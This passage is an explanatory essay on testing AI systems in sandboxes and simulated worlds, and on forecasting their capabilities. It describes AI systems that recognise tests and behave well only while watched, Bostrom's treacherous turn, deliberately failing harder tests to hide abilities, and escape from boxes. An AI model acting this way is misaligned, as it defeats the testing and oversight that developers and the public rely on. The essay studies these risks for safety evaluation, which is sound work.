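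L(D) = min e(d), taken over all the necessary items d.

One of their examples concerns agents tested in WebArena and ToolSandbox, two environments that supply practice websites and software tools. A high success rate in these tests doesn't support the claim that an agent is safe to use with real accounts unless the tests also show that the permission controls would contain an agent with that access. Without that evidence, the grade for containment is Absent, even if the records are complete and the runs repeatable, both of which would earn a Strong grade. More successful tasks would not change the containment grade, though the testers can still claim that the agent completes tasks with the practice tools it had.

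Under the rule, tampering with records creates false support for a claim only if it raises the lowest grade, so evaluators have the most reason to protect the records behind their weakest evidence.

Singh and colleagues report no new experiments, and the grades in their examples are their own judgements. The rule does not produce a probability of safety, and Strong grades throughout would not prove a claim. Two evaluators could also reach different answers if they disagreed about which evidence is necessary. The rule is mainly useful for rejecting claims that lack support. A group testing a partly understood system needs this because it will be tempted to treat a good first result as permission to go further.

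### Limiting what the system can know

A test box can restrict both what an AI can do and what it can know. The forum post *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely* suggests that developers prevent an early AGI from altering its software environment, control its hardware, and perhaps let no data in while it runs. The proposals for simulated worlds go much further, because the AI would never learn that an outside world exists.

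The philosopher David Chalmers presented one way in a 2009 talk. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), he argued that people should first create AI in simulated worlds that they build and monitor. He considered this the most plausible and safest route to AI far beyond human intelligence. He said that the system should receive no external input and that its makers should go slowly. He also called for "no red pills", a reference to *The Matrix*, whose hero takes a red pill and discovers that his world is a simulation.

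Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) examined the argument that recursive self-improvement would lead to an "intelligence explosion". By then he was more doubtful about confinement, and thought a superintelligence that wanted to leave a virtual world almost certainly would. Keeping the system ignorant of the outside is therefore central to the design, because a system that has never considered leaving does not want to.

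In *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (2010), Jacob Cannell proposed raising a community of AIs in a virtual world where they would believe they were human. Information would enter that world only when the designers built it, and afterwards would only flow out. The operators could pause or rewind the world and read the AIs' thoughts. Cannell presented this as an additional safeguard, compatible with other work on making AI friendly.

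His later and more detailed proposal, *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Cannell, 2022), uses a simulated world, or simbox, to test AI designs. The simplest simbox could be a text role-playing game in which a language model describes the world to the agents. More complex ones would resemble Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. Eventually they would resemble a realistic world, usually with magic in place of technology. Human judges would score how the agents treat one another. The agents would not know about the judges or receive the scores, so they could not learn to please the judges. For the riskiest agents, nothing would leave the simulation except perhaps a score.

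Cannell's agents would live at a pre-technological level and lack even the concepts of computation and simulation. He argues that a mind with great potential can do little without the accumulated knowledge of a technical civilisation. Someone with von Neumann's gifts who was born in a village around 400 BCE might have become a Pythagoras, but would more likely have become a farmer.

tailcalled wanted something simpler in 2015: a world radically different from ours, with only a slight resemblance at large scales. In the same discussion, the user dxu suggested Conway's Game of Life. This is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes to life, and every other cell is dead at the next step. These few rules can produce patterns that carry out any computation, so in principle someone could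 build an AI out of the cells themselves.

The experimenters would never interact with the AI. They would also limit the available computing power, so that if the AI began to improve itself and needed more computation per step, it would run more slowly from their point of view, giving them time to switch it off. The AI would not notice the slowdown, because its whole world would slow down with it.

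### Could the system work out that it is in a box?

tailcalled asked how an AI would find out that it was in a box if nobody told it. The user Wes_W answered that people worked out that nuclear fusion occurs inside stars, which nobody has ever seen, and have also thought of the idea that our own world is a simulation. A safety proposal should not assume that an AI will do worse. When tailcalled objected that thinking needs evidence, Wes_W pointed out that the AI could gather evidence inside its world. tailcalled then claimed that the box is perfect, because the AI could not discover a prison hidden in the laws of physics. Wes_W replied that merely asserting this dodged the question, and asked for a concrete proposal. dxu offered the Game of Life in response, and Wes_W found it more workable than expected.

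The dispute is clearer in terms of probability. If an AI updates its beliefs correctly, then

odds of a box after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | box) / P(evidence | no box).

tailcalled's argument is that in a simple and entirely lawful world the last fraction equals 1. Everything the AI sees would be equally likely with or without a box, so no amount of intelligence would help. This is correct as far as it goes, but the odds may be high to begin with. Chalmers, in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, argues that we cannot rule out being in a simulation ourselves, and Prinz (2013) points out that if we could make virtual copies of ourselves, we might be such copies now and be unable to tell. An AI could reason in the same way without finding any flaw in its world.

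The fraction may also differ from 1. tailcalled suggested making processors in the simulated world out of a scarce material, so that the AI could not use more computing power than the experimenters had. The user Gurkenglas pointed out that a worldwide limit on processing power is itself evidence of a box. tailcalled agreed, but added that the strength of this evidence depends on what the AI expects an unsimulated universe to be like. If the AI is initially 10% confident that it is in a box, and such a limit is four times as likely in a box as outside one, observing the limit raises its confidence to about 31%.

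Richer worlds probably contain more clues that they are simulated. A critic of Cannell's 2010 proposal argued that a world with no apparent designer must start from something very simple, and that running it until it produces a civilisation would take an impossible amount of computation. Shortcuts would reduce the computation but leave traces. Cannell replied that the operators need not start at the beginning, and that AIs whose senses formed inside the simulation would be easy to fool. But his answer relies on the AIs never measuring their world very closely, which is strange to expect of systems intended to do science.

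The system's own construction could also be a clue. An AI built from cells in the Game of Life is made of the same material as everything else in its world. But in the Factorio test, the AI's program would run outside the game, and a system that could examine that program might notice that it was not part of the game world. Factorio also fits tailcalled's requirement of an uninformative world rather badly, because it is full of conveyor belts, trains and other machines that people designed to be recognisable to other people.

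Even if the AI suspects it is in a box, it may know too little about its makers to do anything about it. This claim is weaker than saying the box is perfect, but more convincing. Critics of both writers cited *That Alien Message*, a story in which people learn a remarkable amount from regularities in a stream of bits. Cannell answered that the story depends on outsiders sending a message, so operators could avoid the problem by sending nothing. tailcalled also thought the AI would not have enough information about people to manipulate them.

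An AI can spoil the test without leaving the box if it suspects that someone is judging it. Cannell's 2022 essay treats this as a larger problem than escape. An agent that has never heard of computers may still come to believe in an afterlife that rewards good conduct, as many human societies have, and behave well for that reason. Cannell therefore prefers worlds whose inhabitants have no such belief, or whose religions reward arbitrary things unrelated to kindness. The testers may also be unable to tell what the agent suspects. The user chaosmage argued that this leaves them worse off than the gatekeeper of an ordinary box, who at least knows that the AI is aware of being in one.

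### What the system's ignorance costs

An AI from a simulated world is less useful to us if that world is very different from ours. In the 2015 discussion, the user Transfuturist asked tailcalled and the others what use an AI from the Game of Life would be. Its concepts would have so little in common with ours that its behaviour would not predict how an AI would behave in the real world, and a grid large enough for anything interesting would need far too much computation. To solve real problems, an AI has to learn about the real world, including how people behave. tailcalled had assumed that the AI would learn this later, but once it does, the box no longer limits what it knows.

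Cannell ran into the same difficulty in 2010. He considered changing the simulated world's history and science so that its inhabitants would think AI very difficult and be less likely to suspect that they were AIs. But he admitted that too many changes would make the inhabitants less useful for developing the technologies he wanted. Even if the world is realistic enough for useful work, it is uncertain whether AIs that behave well inside it would also behave well toward people outside it.

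Today's large language models don't fit this design. Their training text is about our world, and includes discussions of AI safety, descriptions of tests and stories about machines in boxes. Such a model may know what a sandbox is before its first test, and experimenters have measured how often models recognise that they are in one. Cannell recommended against using a simbox to test any advanced system trained on much of the internet, because it would be hard to contain and its awareness could spoil the test. He expected AGI to come from more brain-like systems that grow up inside their simulated worlds, and thought transformers, the networks behind today's language models, were unlikely to reach AGI in their 2022 form.

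A developer could train a new network only on experience from a simulated world. This could show whether the learning method works, and perhaps how agents of that design tend to treat one another. But the network would be a different system from the language model the company plans to use, with different knowledge and possibly different behaviour. With a model already trained on text about our world, developers have to rely mainly on limiting what it can do.

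## What good behaviour in a box says about friendliness

Suppose the container holds, nobody tampers with the records, and the system behaves well throughout its test. The less likely an unfriendly system would have been to behave the same way, the more confident the testers should become that this one is friendly. If nearly every unfriendly system would also have passed, passing is very weak evidence of friendliness, however demanding the test looked.

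### What a pass is worth

The following numbers are invented. Before the test, the testers think there is a 50% chance that the system is friendly. A friendly system passes 99% of the time and fails 1% of the time by accident. An unfriendly system passes 10% of the time if it does not recognise the test. If it recognises the test, it behaves as a friendly system would and passes 99% of the time.

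Let q be the probability that an unfriendly system recognises the test. Its overall chance of passing is then

u = 0.1(1 − q) + 0.99q.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability of friendliness after each result:

- after a pass: 0.99/(0.99 + u)
- after a failure: 0.01/(0.01 + 1 − u)

The initial 50% cancels out because it is the same for both kinds of system.

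| Chance that an unfriendly system recognises the test (q) | Friendly, after a pass | Friendly, after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 52% | 9% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

A pass loses most of its value as evidence long before recognition is certain, but a failure does not. At q = 0.9, a pass raises the probability of friendliness by only two percentage points, while a failure lowers it by about 41. Friendly systems hardly ever fail this test, so most failures come from unfriendly systems that did not recognise it.

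At q = 1, a failure is also uninformative, because both kinds of system fail only by accident, one time in a hundred. In practice, testers see more than whether the system passed. If the log shows the system copying itself to another computer, they have good reason to worry even at q = 1, since a friendly system is unlikely to do that by accident.

The asymmetry also depends on the quality of the test. If confusing instructions made friendly systems fail 40% of the time and the other figures stayed the same, a failure at q = 0.5 would lower the probability of friendliness only to about 47%.

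How much additional tests help depends on whether an unfriendly system's chances of recognising them are independent. Suppose an unfriendly system has an independent 50% chance of recognising each test. Ten passes in a row would then raise the probability of friendliness to about 99.7%. Suppose instead that half of unfriendly systems recognise every test and the other half recognise none. Repeated passes would soon rule out the second half but not the first, so the probability of friendliness could never rise above two thirds. The second assumption seems closer to the truth for a system that has learned what tests look like, because it brings the same knowledge to each one.

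### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a case in which passing a sandbox test is worthless as evidence of friendliness. In the passage, reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians, but the accidents become rarer as the software improves, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a much more general system in a sandbox. The system behaves better as the researchers raise its intelligence, so they let it out, with disastrous results.

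Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates more as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and begins to reshape the world according to its own values. The researchers' data are accurate, but the trend reverses at a level of capability they have not tested.

In the simplest version, an AI behaves well to survive and gain strength, as in the last row of the table. Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly, and two of his other versions complicate the example. In one, the AI doesn't mind being destroyed because it expects its makers to build a successor with similar goals, so it malfunctions in some interesting or reassuring way. The engineers who study the failure then trust their next design too much. The failure is still good evidence against the system that failed, but it misleads the engineers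 about the successor.

In the other version, the AI's goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being pleasant and earning money. Later it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. It may hide this idea until nobody can stop it, but the early tests took place before it had the idea, so they would have gone well even if it had never suspected that they were tests. The example's 10% pass rate for an unfriendly system that doesn't recognise the test would then be far too low. Making tests harder to recognise would not solve this problem.

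John Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) examines what follows if one takes the treacherous turn seriously. Danaher starts with an obvious objection to predictions of doom: developers could test an AI repeatedly in a realistic simulation and release it only when it seems benevolent. Bostrom argues that we can't infer that an AI is benevolent because it seems so. Danaher compares this with the sceptical theists' reply to the argument that pointless suffering is evidence against God. They say that suffering may seem pointless to us and still serve some good beyond our understanding.

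Danaher thinks the argument may prove too much. Bostrom also allows that an AI might conceal its abilities and deliberately fail the harder tests. If so, any unimpressive AI might be a dangerous one waiting to act, including Danaher's examples of Google's self-driving car and IBM's question-answering system Watson. One response is that this is absurd, like refusing to believe that the sun will rise tomorrow because past sunrises do not prove it. People would then be right to keep relying on cautious testing. The opposite response is that Bostrom is right, in which case people should be even more worried than he is and should perhaps stop all AI research. In support of the second response, Danaher says that observations in a contrived box are a narrow basis for conclusions about an AI's ultimate intentions.

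Testers need neither response if they treat deception as a matter of probability. A pass can still be informative even if the system might have recognised the test. In the example, if q is 1%, a pass raises the probability of friendliness to about 90%. Watson could hardly have known that it was being tested, so its q was close to zero. The value of q is much less obvious for current models, though experimenters have begun to measure it. Danaher is right that the mere possibility of deception should not decide the matter, but deception has become considerably more likely since he wrote.

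Bostrom allows for a "conception of deception", the moment when an AI first realises it ought to deceive its makers. For a short time afterwards, it may not yet have hidden this realisation. Danaher points out that, on Bostrom's account, the AI might soon hide it by disguising its planning as some innocuous process. This possibility is still a reason to test frequently while a system is becoming more capable, since a single test at the end would probably miss the moment.

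### Rare failures

A system that never tries to deceive anyone may still do something harmful on rare occasions, and a short test may miss it. If the system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean series, statisticians commonly set this chance to 5%:

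(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed that no patient in their series of operations had died or suffered complications. The paper credits the formula to Hanley and gives it for n above 30.

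After 3,000 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. If people then use the system ten million times, a failure rate within that bound could produce up to 10,000 failures. There may be none, but the test cannot distinguish a perfect system from one that fails once in several thousand uses. To lower the bound to 1 in 10 million, the testers would need 30 million clean trials, three times the number of expected uses.

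Engineers have faced this problem with software for decades. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses an often quoted requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this from failure-free running alone would take three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years on a single machine.

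Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as a program improves. In failure data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Frequent faults tend to appear early, so the ones that remain are rare and take a long time to find. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time.

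Adjusting the AIs' morality until they act sensibly, as tailcalled proposes, creates two problems. Each adjustment produces a somewhat different system, so the old system's clean trials may not apply to it. The adjustments can also select for passing by luck. If the testers try up to 20 unfriendly versions, each with an independent 10% chance of passing, and stop at the first pass, there is about an 88% chance that they end up with an unfriendly version that has passed. They can reduce this risk by reserving some tests for the version they intend to release.

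Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers have made large numbers of simulated trials practical. Doubts about the testing equipment then matter more, including whether the method of deciding which results are correct is reliable. If an automatic grader misses half of all failures, the bound on the failure rate after n apparently clean trials is about 6/n. If it never detects a particular kind of failure, no number of trials can put a bound on how common that kind is.

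Testers can also get more information from each query by having the model answer it many times. A single output shows only whether a bad behaviour occurred, while repeated answers can be used to estimate the probability p that the query produces it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast risk when a model receives many more queries, where much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest p. Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and assume that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

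For example, suppose the worst query in a hundred has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in a thousand has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The logarithm of the probability has halved. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query in 10,000 will produce the behaviour about 3% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 18% of the time. Testers might be able to predict this rise from a small test that produced no bad output.

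Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000 queries, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider set of tests, some with as few as 100 queries, 72% of forecasts for the worst query were within that margin, and 34% were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the experiments used Anthropic models from 2024. But the method can at least warn developers about failures they have not yet seen, which the 3/n rule cannot do.

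### When use differs from the test

Both methods assume that the test is a fair sample of later use. Littlewood and Strigini say that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs the program will receive in operation. They add that a program's reliability depends on its environment. The same operating system may be much more reliable at one site than at another, and engineers had no method for predicting reliability in one environment from measurements in another.

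A small difference between the test cases and the real ones can matter a great deal. Suppose a system always fails in a certain situation, which makes up one in 10,000 test cases but one in 100 real ones. A test of 3,000 cases has about a 74% chance of missing that situation entirely. If it does, the testers would report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. In ten million real uses, the system would fail about 100,000 times, ten times the number their bound allows, because they correctly calculated the bound for a mixture of cases that differs from the one in real use.

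Developers can narrow the gap by drawing test cases from a trial with real users, although Jones and colleagues point out that this doesn't cover later changes in how people use the model. A boxed test has another gap, which more cases of the same kind cannot close, because the box keeps the system away from real money, real accounts and people it could harm. The testers therefore have no trials of what it does when it has access to them.

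### Caring about people in a world without them

In the 2015 discussion of tailcalled's proposal, the user gjm raised a similar problem: the values we want an AI to have would look radically different in a universe without us. We might want it to serve us, which makes no sense where we do not exist. Or we might want it to value all intelligent life, which means something different if the AI is the only intelligent life in its world. In gjm's view, we might learn some useful things from a simulated world, but they would overlap very little with what we care about most.

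The difficulty remains if the simulated world has inhabitants. An AI might feed every hungry character in a simulated village because it cares about beings that can suffer, because it cares about anything shaped like a person, or only because it wants the number of hungry characters to be low. All three motives produce the same behaviour if feeding people is the only way to reduce that number. Outside the simulation, where killing hungry people would also reduce it, the third motive could be catastrophic. Testers could expose this motive by making killing possible in the simulation, but they would have to think of the difference first.

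A multiplayer game with humans seemed too dangerous. Besides computer-controlled characters, tailcalled suggested that the testers might let animals play the game, or add copies of the AI with very different goals. These tests would all show how the AI treats substitutes for people, so the testers would still have to argue that it treats people the same way.

tailcalled also made a more modest claim, that this "doable step" would probably help to prevent the worst kinds of paperclip maximiser, an AI that turns everything it can reach into some trivial product. This is more convincing because it relies on failures. If an AI dismantles the village for parts, the developers have learned something important about it, even though they would have learned much less if it had left the village alone.

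Accurately simulated people would make a better test. gjm objected that they would require human-level AI and enough computing power to run a great many of them, and that superhuman AI might arrive first. Language models can now imitate human characters with fairly little computing power, so that part of the objection is weaker than it was in 2015. But a capable AI might recognise an imitation, and might reasonably treat it differently from a person.

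Tailcalled's batch of tests and proofs would add more to the evidence from a single game if its parts could fail for different reasons. An AI that can recognise one game as a test can probably recognise the others too. A proof about how the program handles its goals, or an inspection of its internal workings, could add more than another game because neither relies on how the AI chooses to behave.

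### Values that change later

Another user, ChristianKl, thought the difficult parts were keeping an AI's values stable when it modified itself and getting it to handle complex problems properly, rather than getting it to act sensibly in the medium term. One such problem was avoiding "wireheading everyone", which here means giving people artificial pleasure in place of what they value. tailcalled answered with the boxed test of simple, measurable values.

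Testing an AI in isolation would usefully check whether it preserves a simple goal, such as producing as many goods as possible, while it rewrites itself. If it fails, nobody should trust it to preserve a more complicated goal. A pass is harder to interpret because testers can measure the output of goods exactly, but they have no comparable measure of treating people decently, so they could miss a gradual change in that value.

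Even for the simple goal, a clean record is good evidence about only a limited number of further modifications. Suppose each modification has the same unknown chance of changing the AI's values, and the testers initially consider every possible chance equally likely. After n modifications without a change in values, the probability that the next m will also leave them intact is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After a clean test of 1,000 modifications, this probability is about one in two for the next 1,000 and about one in eleven for the next 10,000. The testers may have good reason to start with a more optimistic assumption, for example if they understand how the AI checks its own changes. But the chance that a modification changes the AI's values may also increase as the AI begins to make larger modifications than any in the test.

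The user kingmaker pointed out that an AI's values might also change without deliberate self-modification. Even if testers could be certain that an AI was friendly, errors in its everyday operation might act like mutations and gradually make it less so. kingmaker gave no estimate of how likely this is. If it happens at all, developers would need to repeat the pre-release test while people are using the system.

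Stable values may be dangerous too. Throughout Bostrom's example, the AI wants to make its sponsor happy, and only its understanding of how to do so changes. A test that tracked its goal would correctly show that the goal had stayed the same. Testers would also have to ask what that goal would lead a more capable system to do, which they cannot observe in the system they have.

### Karnofsky's four difficulties

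In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky gives four reasons to distrust apparent success. He contrasts AI with cars. A crash test gives a fairly good idea of what would happen in a real crash, and a driver can discover a faulty steering wheel on a quiet road. If problems remain, the worst result is usually a few accidents and a recall.

Karnofsky names the first difficulty after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while concealing his use of banned drugs. Suppose developers notice that their AI sometimes deceives them, change its training, and then catch it less often. The AI may have become more honest, become better at deception, or learned to deceive only when it is unlikely to be caught. He thinks the last result could be useful if developers keep checking the AI at random in real use, because it would then often expect to be caught. But its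 good behaviour would depend on continued checking.

Karnofsky's second difficulty is that an AI may behave well while people can modify it or shut it down, and behave differently when they no longer can. Similarly, King Lear gives up his throne to the daughters who flatter him, and they turn on him once they have power. Nobody can run a clean test of how an AI will behave once people can no longer stop it. The version of the essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky's blog, compares this with the Volkswagen scandal. Volkswagen programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators discovered this by testing cars on the road and by understanding the device that switched the controls. Testing an AI in the equivalent of road conditions would mean giving it a real chance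 to take over, and its internal workings may be too obscure for anyone to find what would change its behaviour.

The third difficulty is like studying human medicine using only mice. When Karnofsky wrote, few AI systems seemed able to deceive their supervisors in the way he feared, so researchers had little to study. He expected this shortage to be temporary, and it has eased. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were capable enough to study. Karnofsky also worried that by the time suitable systems existed, companies would be copying them and putting them to work so fast that researchers would have little time to learn from them.

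The fourth difficulty concerns AIs far more capable than people, and Karnofsky compares it to preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials. Such AIs might coordinate so well that people could not use one to supervise another, or they might alter their own internal workings to mislead anyone inspecting them. Methods that worked on human-level systems might then fail without any visible sign. Karnofsky is not confident either way about whether this will happen. It is the hardest of the four difficulties to address with a boxed test, because it concerns systems that do not exist yet.

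The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra offers an analogy in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to choose an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials the child designs. Some applicants sincerely want to help, some want to please the child in the short term, and some want the money. The analogy is a little too pessimistic for a first boxed test, because a developer can inspect an AI's internals and rerun it from a saved state, and early systems may be much less capable than their testers. It fits better as the systems become more capable.

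Karnofsky suggests a few partial remedies. Researchers could learn to read an AI's internal workings well enough to detect deception. They could also simulate opportunities to disempower people and train the AI not to take them, or deliberately build models that show early forms of deception while the stakes are low. The Lance Armstrong objection applies to training on simulated opportunities, since the AI might learn to recognise the simulations.

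### Moral objections

gjm had a moral objection to accurate simulated people as well as a practical one. If an AI might eat or torture models of us, creating them for a test is arguably "grossly immoral". Their suffering would matter for the same reason as ours, if they can suffer. The user dxu proposed placing several human-level intelligences in the simulated world to see how the AI treated them, and explicitly set ethical constraints aside. tailcalled's Factorio test mostly avoids the problem, because the game's aliens do not act like persons and killing them is not morally troubling.

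Making the characters more like us improves the test of how an AI treats people, but it also makes the characters more likely to have experiences and so to suffer. The same applies to Cannell's simulated communities, where the agents under test are also the potential victims. A test of an unfriendly design might have to include many such agents before it showed anything.

Testers can reduce the harm without losing much evidence. If an AI clearly sets out to hurt the inhabitants, that intention already counts as a failure, so the testers can stop the run before it does so. They can also begin with very simple characters and move on to more realistic ones only if the AI treats the simple ones well. But an AI that passes all the early stages will eventually meet the most realistic characters, and if it has only been pretending to be friendly, it will harm them.

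The boxed system may have interests too. Its makers confine it and may deceive it about its world, change its values when they dislike the results, and erase it between tests. These are probably just operations on a program if the system has no experiences, but some of them may wrong it if it does.

It is hard to tell whether a contained AI has experiences. In *Detecting Synthetic Phenomenology in a Contained Artificial General Intelligence*, Pittman and Hanks (2020) note that containment puts a barrier between the system and the instruments meant to examine it. Existing tests also tend to assume that machine consciousness would resemble ours and that a system's responses do not come from an illusion. Pittman and Hanks conclude that our present understanding of human beings does not let anyone know for certain whether something has experiences. Their paper is speculative and proposes no working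 test.

The system's own statements do not settle whether it can suffer. A language model can describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels anything, because its training text contains many such descriptions, and an AI that is trying to leave its box has a reason to claim that it is suffering. A denial is no more reliable if the developers trained the system to give one. Testers who take the possibility of suffering seriously can still avoid distressing scenarios that the test does not need. They can also save a copy of the system's state outside the test machine before each reset, so that the reset can be undone.

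## Measuring whether a system works and how capable it is

Testing whether a system works is easier than testing whether it is friendly, because a system that cannot yet learn or plan cannot hide this. Testers can also start with very small systems. After inspecting the code and trying the parts separately, developers of language models usually train miniature versions of their planned design. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes such experiments as ubiquitous. For instance, developers train small models on different mixtures of text, evaluate them, and then train the large model on the mixture that seems best.

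Training a miniature takes little computing power, and the miniature is too weak to do much harm. If it fails to learn, its mechanism may be broken, but the cause may also be badly chosen settings, such as how far the training program shifts the weights at each step. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with between 4 million and 268 million parameters (adjustable weights). The smallest took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. The researchers were looking for a scaling law, a formula for how a model's prediction error falls as the model and its training data grow. They found no law with 4 combinations of settings at each size, and could not fit one reliably with 16. The law was visible but imprecise with 64, and accurate only with 256.

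Small models are more sensitive to their settings than larger ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore all miss about 72% of the time for the smaller model and about 27% for the larger one. A team whose small model performs badly should try many more settings before giving up on the design.

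### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an attempt to predict a large model's performance from much smaller ones. The company first predicted GPT-4's final loss, the measure of its prediction error, on a body of code that was not in the training data. It used the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where C is the amount of computation used in training, or compute, and c is the error that remains however much compute the developer adds. OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without using any partial results, and the prediction was very accurate.

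It is hard to tell from a model's loss what it can do, so OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from the HumanEval test. It based the prediction on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and assumed that the average of −log(pass rate) falls as a power law in compute.

Suppose, for example, that the average is 4 at a ten-thousandth of the full compute and 3 at a thousandth, which correspond to typical pass rates of about 2% and 5%. This tenfold increase in compute multiplied the average by 0.75. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the average at full compute should be 3 × 0.75³, or about 1.27, which means a pass rate of about 28%. Small errors in the small runs grow over such a long extrapolation. If the true multiplier were 0.8, the pass rate would be only about 22%, and if it were 0.7, about 36%.

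OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published results for one group closely matched the prediction, and OpenAI reports that its predictions for four others were almost as accurate. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In all the examples it sees first, good bets won and bad bets lost, but in the test question a good bet loses or a bad one wins. Earlier models had become worse at this task as they grew, but GPT-4 did well, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

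A more serious limit for a first test is that the method can predict how an ability will grow only if small models already show a trace of it. OpenAI could not estimate extremely low pass rates, so it could use only problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once in a large number of attempts.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that larger models have and smaller ones do not, which it calls emergent. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a set of simple arithmetic problems, and scores rose sharply at that size.

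One case shows how developers can misread a failure. Given one example, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the design or the training method might be the cause, and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM, a much larger model of the same general kind, later scored above chance without the proposed change.

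Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has five digits, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting all five right is p^5, while the expected number of wrong digits is 5(1 − p).

| Chance that each digit is right | Whole answer right | Expected wrong digits |
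|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The last column falls steadily, while the middle one stays near zero and then rises sharply. A short test exaggerates the effect. A model with a 3% chance of answering each question correctly will get every question wrong in a 20-question test about half the time, so it may seem to lack an ability that it has weakly.

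Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. When they gave the GPT-3 models more arithmetic problems, even the small ones scored above chance. They also made image models appear to jump in ability by deliberately choosing harsh scoring methods.

This explains many of the jumps, but probably not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams using gradual measures, such as the probability the model gave to the right answer. Performance still began to improve markedly only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot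 solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers, whatever the scoring measure. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also concludes that gradual measures smooth out some jumps but not others.

An all-or-nothing score may also be right for safety testing. If a break-in requires five successful steps in a row, completing four of them may do little damage. The ability to do serious harm can then appear suddenly, even though the skill behind it has improved steadily. Testers should record the success rate of each step as well as the final result, because those rates will give an earlier warning.

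### Forecasts since GPT-4

Predicting performance on particular tasks remains difficult. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18, or 39%. In the others, performance fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, fluctuated widely or showed no trend. The pattern could also depend on experimental details. A test of common sense gave an erratic trend in one study and a clean one in another that used a different number of answer choices, among other changes.

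Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers, as *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) points out. If a model's probability for the right answer rises from 30% to 40%, but its probability for one wrong answer rises from 25% to 45%, its score on the question drops from one to zero because the wrong answer is now the most probable.

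Other researchers are more hopeful. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) forecasts test results directly from training compute. The 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues relies on earlier evidence that models with the same pretraining data and the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities. A developer is therefore in a fairly good position to make forecasts if it enlarges its own design without changing the data, but in a much worse position if it changes the data too.

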